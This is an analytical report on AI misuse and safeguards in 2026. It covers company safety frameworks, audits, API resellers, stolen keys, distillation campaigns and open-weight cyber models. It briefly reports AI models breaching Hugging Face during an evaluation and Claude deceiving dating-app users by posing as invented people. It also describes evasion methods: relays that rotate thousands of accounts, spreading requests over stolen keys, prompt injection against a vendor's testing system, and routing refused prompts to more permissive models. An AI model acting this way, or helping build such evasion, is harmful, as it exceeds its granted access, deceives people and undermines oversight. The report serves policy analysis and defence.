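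A grade from CAISI might have carried more weight, though perhaps not that Friday. Other government agencies did not review the order, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Even a quick attempt to reproduce the finding and try it on other models would probably have taken more than 90 minutes.

Officials also had concerns that no jailbreak scale could address. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order fits this explanation because it covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected partners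 with fewer safeguards. A partner who already has that model has little need to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

Trust mattered too. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. Even if the company privately considered the finding CJS-0, it might have avoided the order by temporarily blocking requests to repair code while both sides examined the report. The block would have annoyed programmers for a few days, but the suspension took the whole model away from them for more than two weeks.

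An agreed scale would therefore probably not have prevented the order, but it might have shortened the suspension. Once talks began, both sides needed to decide what Anthropic had to fix and how well. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. With a scale and a tester that both sides trusted, they could have agreed on a realistic condition, such as no known jailbreak above CJS-1, and CAISI could have checked whether Fable 5 met it.

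## Security frameworks and outside checks on them

Anthropic and US officials argued over Fable 5's safeguards after customers had started using the model. Leading AI companies try to settle such questions earlier through safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. These policies differ from the shared security guides that Google, MITRE, NIST and OWASP publish for any organisation that builds or uses AI, which list threats and good practices but don't commit anyone to holding back a model.

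### Shared security guides

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), from 2023, advises organisations to monitor the inputs and outputs of their AI systems for anomalies and to use threat intelligence to anticipate attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to the ATT&CK catalogue, covers attacks on AI systems. Investigators can use it to describe an attack in standard terms, but it imposes no duties. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, gives more guidance on handling reports. It recommends that organisations monitor a system after release, collect input from users, and track and respond to incidents. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it.

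All four guides are voluntary, and none sets a minimum share of misuse to catch or a deadline for fixing a reported jailbreak. They are most useful to companies that build products on someone else's model. For example, a bank that adds an AI agent to its website could use OWASP's list to limit the damage from a hidden instruction. The guides are little help in deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

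### What the companies' own frameworks require

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, to carry out a whole attack without human help, or both, but the details vary a lot. Meta's first threshold is an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, while Google DeepMind's is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The Forum acknowledges that companies have to decide for themselves how much help counts as significant. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions.

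The Forum also notes that frameworks generally have no threshold for models that help highly skilled, well-funded attackers. The GTG-1002 case showed that this gap is serious, because a model may help a state-sponsored group attack many organisations at once even if the group learns nothing new from it.

The Forum describes detecting misuse with classifiers, probes and monitoring of each user's behaviour over time. It recommends testing each safeguard alone and then all of them together, since the combination can have weaknesses that no single safeguard has. It also recommends that companies keep measuring the accuracy of their detection after release. The Forum sets no pass mark for these tests, and its report does not cover jailbreak prevention.

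Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence" to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks. The policy also recommends that all leading developers restrict what their models will do or quickly detect and act on violations of their usage policies. Developers should also make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures, according to the policy. It doesn't define "quickly", so nobody could use it to show that a two-week delay was too long.

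One of Anthropic's plans is easier to measure. By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It could test this by giving both groups the same model for the same period and counting the jailbreaks each finds.

### From capability test to release: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

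A model meets the Critical definition if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition contains no test score, so OpenAI's staff have to judge whether the evidence as a whole meets it. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence in this way, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

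OpenAI evaluated Astra using public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits. The perfect score is evidence of great ability, but the benchmark can't measure how far that ability extends beyond it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

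OpenAI's safeguards for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of the tools it used, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

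For evidence that these safeguards were good enough, OpenAI ran tests with known jailbreaks and reviewed a security incident from that summer, in which its own models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, and said Astra's were stronger. This suggests that Astra's safeguards would prevent a repeat of that incident, but it is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who deliberately looks for a way round them.

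The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the Critical rating.

| Step | What OpenAI did | What an outsider can check |
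|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Ran public and private benchmarks and consulted experts | Results on public benchmarks, given similar access to the model |
| Threshold | Rated Astra Critical | The published definition, but not the private test results |
| Safeguard | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, trained the model to refuse, and limited its strongest cyber functions | Refusals and access limits, but not isolation or encryption |
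| Evidence that the safeguard suffices | Tested known jailbreaks and re-examined a past incident | Little, except for testers to whom OpenAI gives special access |
| Release decision | Released the model on 3 September | The date and the outcome, but not the internal discussion |

Outsiders can check the early stages of the process better than the final ones. OpenAI warned in early August that Astra might reach the threshold, but outsiders had only two days to question the final rating before the release.

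### Whether frameworks change decisions

That August warning is the best evidence that a framework affected a decision. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work and slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the slowdown is consistent with the company following its own rules. One of the safeguards, new monitoring, had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

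But the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI might have paused after the incident even without a framework. The framework probably still had some influence, because it gave staff an agreed rule to point to before anyone had confirmed how capable the model was.

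OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that August, while it was still assessing the first model to approach its top cyber level. Some rules may have worked badly in practice, and a company should be able to correct them, but rewriting them during an assessment also gives it a chance to fit them to the release it wants. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

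Anthropic's framework may have helped produce better classifiers. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy changes still lists the safeguards it planned in October 2024 for models that could help people make weapons. They included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower checks by stronger models, and rapid retraining when someone found a new jailbreak. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers the following year. This order suggests that the framework gave the work a purpose and a deadline, though Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway.

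The threshold table in Anthropic's current policy has no row for cyberattacks, although the Forum listed a cyber threshold for the company as of January 2026. Anthropic nevertheless gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a much larger safety margin than those of any earlier model. A company can evidently build strict safeguards without a formal threshold. A threshold matters more when safeguards are expensive or unpopular and managers are tempted to leave them out.

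Critics object that companies design, run and grade these tests themselves. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance shows why this matters. The company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic itself judged the risk minimal in every case. It also set itself a longer interval between evaluations, six months instead of three, for the sensible reason that it wanted to avoid rushed tests.

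Companies can also withdraw larger promises. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic can now cite competition to justify releasing a model that the old policy would have held back. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

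The Astra case counts against the strongest version of the objection, because OpenAI could have avoided extra restrictions by rating the model High instead of Critical. It accepted those restrictions, though the Critical label might also have helped it advertise the model's capabilities to customers. So the frameworks do seem to influence when companies slow down and which safeguards they build. There is much less evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because companies judge that mostly from their own tests.

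### What outside checkers can inspect

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades follow the American university scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
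| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without catching more attackers. Rewarding openness makes sense, because outsiders can't assess a company that publishes nothing. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C overall and a C+ for risk assessment, yet that same month, FAR.AI's testers found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

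Government testers can examine the models themselves. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, which also tested Fable 5's safeguards, leads these evaluations and gets early versions before release, so it may find a weakness while the company can still delay the launch.

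However, the public knows little about the standards the government will apply. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Some secrecy is justified, since a full list of tests could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. But if a company announces that its model has passed, outsiders won't know what the result means.

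Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time without examining whether its classifiers work. In the second, much deeper kind, reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic read a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic has to arrange this only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking skills would not trigger the deeper review automatically.

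Auditors may soon examine more companies more closely. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates to carry it out. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

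The audits may also have little to do with misuse. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described controls that would monitor the models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording covers an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own, as in the Hugging Face incident, but does not clearly cover a criminal who tells a model to break into one. An auditor could approve a company's controls on its own agents without looking at how it finds attackers or handles jailbreak reports.

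If the auditors do examine misuse detection, they will need more than a list of banned accounts, but reading a random sample of the sessions that the company did not flag would take far too long. In the earlier invented example, a monitor at its stricter setting missed 50 harmful sessions among roughly a million. An auditor would have to read about 200,000 unflagged sessions to find ten of those. At ten minutes per session, that would take more than 33,000 hours.

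Auditors could test detection more cheaply by running harmless imitations of attacks from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the staff who monitor traffic. If the company caught 40 of 100 such tests, the auditors would estimate its detection rate for attacks of that kind at 40%, and they could record how long each detection took. They could also test how the company handles reported flaws by submitting jailbreaks under ordinary names and timing the fixes. The results would depend on how realistic the imitations were, but the company would not have chosen or graded the tests.

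## Stolen keys, resellers and identity checks

A ban works best against attackers who would struggle to get another account. In several of Anthropic's 2026 cases, the attackers had little to lose from a ban because they were using accounts that belonged to a reseller or to a business whose API key they had stolen.

### Why companies bar some countries

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason, while The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes a broader reason, "legal, regulatory, and security risks". One of Anthropic's worries is that Chinese AI labs could copy abilities from American models and pass them to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. Anthropic also doesn't support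 use from Russia or Iran.

Many people in barred countries want AI models for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Resellers sell access to people like these, and attackers can hide among the resellers' customers.

### How resold access works

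A reseller first collects many accounts, either by opening them with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards or by taking them over with stolen keys. Its customers send requests to the reseller's server, called a relay. The relay forwards each request to the AI company through one of the accounts and passes the answer back. If the company closes that account, the relay uses another.

Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters". They spread their traffic over its API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In China, such services are known as transfer stations. Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, described them in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), transfer stations charge a fraction of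 the official price.

They can do this partly because someone else, such as the owner of a stolen key or card, often pays for the computing. Resellers can also cut costs by sharing a few flat-rate subscriptions among many customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes relays that earn more from the same conversations by recording users' requests and selling the logs as training data. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind, and that another Chinese company, MiniMax, used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so account bans don't affect it directly.

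Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### What a relay does to detection

Monitoring a user over time only makes sense if each account has one user. The account used to draft the grant application on the smallpox family of viruses in about an hour was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If one customer asks about a weakness in some software and another asks about remote access, a monitor might mistake two harmless questions for preparation for a break-in. It could also miss a real attack if the relay sends each of the attacker's requests through a different account.

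A relay also hides the customer's location, as a VPN does. The US agencies also say that the networks remove identifying metadata automatically.

Some users don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, an engineer building a system for a state-owned company, sent requests containing internal code and working credentials. Another, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An investigator who found that conversation could easily conclude that the user had evaded Anthropic's country rule, although the user had chosen a Chinese model. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools.

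When Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the operator can often replace them quickly. In May 2026, the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

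Bans can still make resale more expensive:

added cost per request = price of a new account / requests it handles before the ban

Suppose a new account costs a reseller $5 (an invented price). If the account handles 5,000 requests before it is banned, replacing it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request. If it is banned after 50, replacing it adds ten cents per request, which might eliminate the reseller's discount. So banning accounts a hundred times sooner could hurt a reseller much more than banning twice as many late.

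### Three thefts of API keys

Anthropic says most stolen access that reaches resellers comes from customers who accidentally exposed their keys, for example in public code, mobile apps or websites. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing power. The key also hides the thief's identity, because the provider's records attribute the thief's requests to the key's owner.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. The affiliates also stole keys to AI services during break-ins, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. These attacks appeared under the name of the key's owner, which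 had itself been hacked.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe in the spring of 2026. For a month, the hacktivist searched public software packages for keys, checked which ones worked, and spread requests over them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, stealing data that included records of party members and donors.

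Anthropic doesn't explain why these two cases lasted so long or how they were detected. Spreading the work over several keys probably helped the hacktivist, because each owner would have seen only a modest rise in use. An established business with a real payment history also looks less suspicious than a new account.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist who had previously attacked hotel booking companies, hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The system then gave the attacker the vendor's keys for several AI providers, and the attacker switched to those keys to continue attacking the vendor and others. A follow-up campaign tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took keys from its customers,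 and that nobody broke into its own systems.

When a key is stolen, the provider or the owner has to cancel it, and the owner has to find out how the thief got it, or the replacement may be stolen the same way. Banning the account would be a mistake because it would cut off the victim. An identity check wouldn't help, since the owner would pass it. Classifiers that check the text still work, because a request for ransomware is harmful no matter whose key is used. They help less with dual-use requests, because a request for an exploit may look like normal business if the key belongs to a security company.

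### Distillation campaigns as a test of bans

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies, including Anthropic, often do this with their own models. Anthropic uses the term illicit distillation for covert, large-scale collection of its models' answers without permission. The campaigns it describes are a useful test of bans because they were large and continued for months while Anthropic tried to stop them. All figures for these campaigns come from Anthropic.

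In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It announced new detection tools and stricter checks at the same time, but the largest campaign came afterwards. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic linked 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba.

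The first count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second 1.6 million. The campaign did not necessarily speed up that much, because Anthropic may have found some of the earlier traffic later. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count fell in May or later, about 122 million others either took place after 5 June or were missing from that count, so Anthropic had either failed to stop most of the campaign or failed to detect it.

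Anthropic says the operators used two main pools of accounts. When it banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Moonshot also continued after the February accusations. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by then, and attributed another 23 million between May and July.

How easily a company can spot such accounts depends partly on how much each one does. The last column of this table shows Anthropic's totals divided by the number of accounts and the number of days.

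| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

No limit on a single account's activity would have caught Moonshot's relay without also catching a huge number of honest customers, because plenty of ordinary users send a chatbot six requests a day. Anthropic could only find the relay by noticing what its accounts had in common.

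These campaigns are strong evidence that bans alone do not keep out a large organisation that can afford thousands of spare accounts, but weaker evidence about a lone fraudster, who may give up after losing two or three. To measure a ban's effect properly, Anthropic would have to compare an operation's traffic in the weeks before and after the ban, and it has not published those figures.

### The replies from China

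MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to Babu's Reuters report, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

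China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, though it was responding to the US agencies' advisory, a day before Anthropic's September report came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the claims are groundless, that distillation is common practice everywhere, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models themselves. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and evasion of its country rule. The ministry did not address those in the statement as Xinhua reports it.

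Outsiders can't check the evidence well. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the US government's earlier claims against Moonshot. Anthropic has since published much more detail, but not the account data needed to confirm its attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The US advisory gives Anthropic's claims some support. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory names Alibaba, Moonshot and four others, and alleges that Chinese companies also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It is unclear how far the agencies relied on what the AI companies told them.

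For judging bans, whether the operators worked for Alibaba matters less than whether the same operation ran both pools. If it did, the ban failed to stop it, even if Anthropic named the wrong company. If the pools belonged to unrelated customers of one reseller, the ban may have worked on some of them.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

Anthropic now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. In the February cases, its clues included the usual shared addresses and payment methods, as well as traffic that rose and fell in step across accounts. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same operators on their own services confirmed some of the attributions.

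The US agencies suggest further signs, such as new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because none of them sees the whole network. SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say in the advisory who would organise this or how the law would protect the companies taking part.

Linking accounts works less well when several organisations share a relay. Some of the accounts Anthropic connected with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two accounts on the same relay may be unrelated. A company that treats the relay as proof of a common owner could attribute one customer's misuse to another.

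The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, which would make errors harder to correct. Secrecy makes sense against a real distiller, who would otherwise switch accounts. But a business that legitimately sends millions of requests might look like one, and it could hardly appeal a penalty it didn't know about.

### Identity checks

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, the company can require users to prove their identity. It bans the accounts of those who fail. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most.

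Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but it can still shut out some honest users while leaving resellers able to operate. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which resellers run 10,000. The company's warning signs flag 80% of the resellers' accounts and 1% of the others, so it asks 8,000 reseller accounts and 9,900 honest users for identification. If 70% of those reseller accounts fail the check, the company removes 5,600 of them and 4,400 reseller accounts remain. If 5% of the honest users can't or won't provide documents, 495 of them lose access. The resellers can keep serving all their customers if each remaining account handles a little over twice as much traffic.

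These figures are invented, but the 2026 cases suggest that some attackers could pass an identity check. GTG-50020 ran a system that opened accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and completed their identity checks automatically. It also set up imitation verification pages, through which victims completed a genuine identity check while the attacker captured their documents and the verified session. In the cases Anthropic describes, neither method was aimed at its own checks, so the cases don't show how often those checks fail.

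The imitation pages also illustrate a privacy risk of identity checks, since people who are used to showing a passport to AI services may be less suspicious when a fake service requests one. Students and start-ups often have the least evidence to offer when they are checked. A founder's company, for example, may not have an office or public record yet. Chatbot users may also choose not to ask a sensitive question if their legal name would be attached to it.

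### Verified users for dual-use work

For dual-use work, an AI company needs to know what a user is authorised to do as well as who they are. If a bank hires a tester to attack its login page, the tester could show the AI company the contract. After checking it, the company could let the tester use functions that it blocks for everyone else. After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It would combine them with stored logs, information about the user's institution, and classifiers for the most dangerous material. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5 to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limits access to Astra's strongest cyber functions.

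Such programmes could considerably reduce the burden on defenders, because the company would no longer have to rely on classifiers to infer who is making a request. They would also make resale harder, since a reseller can't easily show that 5,000 accounts belong to accredited laboratories. But users would have to prove a connection to an institution the company trusts. An independent security researcher might find that difficult, and a scientist doing harmless work in a barred country might find it impossible.

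Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves, because someone using a stolen one would face fewer restrictions and look more legitimate. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A company would therefore have to monitor verified users' traffic at least as carefully as everyone else's.

A person's record also does not prove what they intend to do. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. A programme that accepted past bounties as proof of good faith might have admitted this attacker.

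## Attackers who switch to another model

An attacker who loses an account, or whose requests a classifier keeps blocking, can switch to another company's model or download one. Nobody knows how many blocked attackers do this, and the published cases come from operations that left traces with the company they were trying to avoid.

### Switching after a block

The clearest case involves Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, known abroad as Z.ai. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of vulnerabilities before releasing GLM-5.3. They wanted a strong American model to solve the exercises so they could train on its answers. They tried Fable first, but its cyber safeguards hindered them and they eventually gave up. They then had another US company's best model solve the exercises, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the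 solutions. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

Anthropic's account is fairly credible on this point because the company is effectively admitting that one of its own models was easier to misuse. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu still collected answers from a leading model.

Zhipu was gathering training data, so it lost little by starting again elsewhere. Switching models in the middle of a break-in might be harder, but software can do it automatically. The reseller platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude had a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, its developer changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. The developer also added a test that failed if a prompt Claude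 would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Switching models hurts an attacker mainly when the substitute is much weaker. A refusal by Claude may have delayed the platform's customers by only seconds. The bird flu researcher who used only Anthropic's weakest models did worse, because those models could offer little more than clerical help.

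### Several models from the start

Some operations use several companies' models even though none of the companies has blocked them. GTG-15001, a Chinese studio, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real people. The studio also paid workers to make video calls and follow users on social media. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos. An image-editing model produced profile pictures.

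The studio probably chose each model for its price or abilities. Claude had received instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and it stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties also used more than one model, and AI agents vetted each model's findings. OpenAI noticed attackers using different models at different stages, which may also reflect preference more than refusals.

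These cases affect what a ban can achieve, though they are not evidence of displacement. If Anthropic had only banned the dating studio's accounts, the paid workers could have kept using suggested replies, so Anthropic also gave the relevant details to the other AI companies. An operation that already has accounts and working software with three providers can replace one of those providers faster than an operation starting from nothing.

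### What an open-weight model changes

If an attacker switches to another hosted model, the new provider can still log the requests, notice the attack and ban the account. No provider can do this if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily.

Attackers have hardly needed to make such changes to recent open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when asked again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

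Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A state intelligence service can buy the hardware, but a lone criminal would probably have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, which would leave a record with the provider.

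### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI measures this gap by finding the hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model may get stuck when it struggles with long tasks, even if it has the hacking skill.

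Kimi K3 came out that same month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tried it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did much worse on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

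In October, the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Zhipu had sought hacking answers from American models before this release, but the result doesn't show how much those answers contributed.

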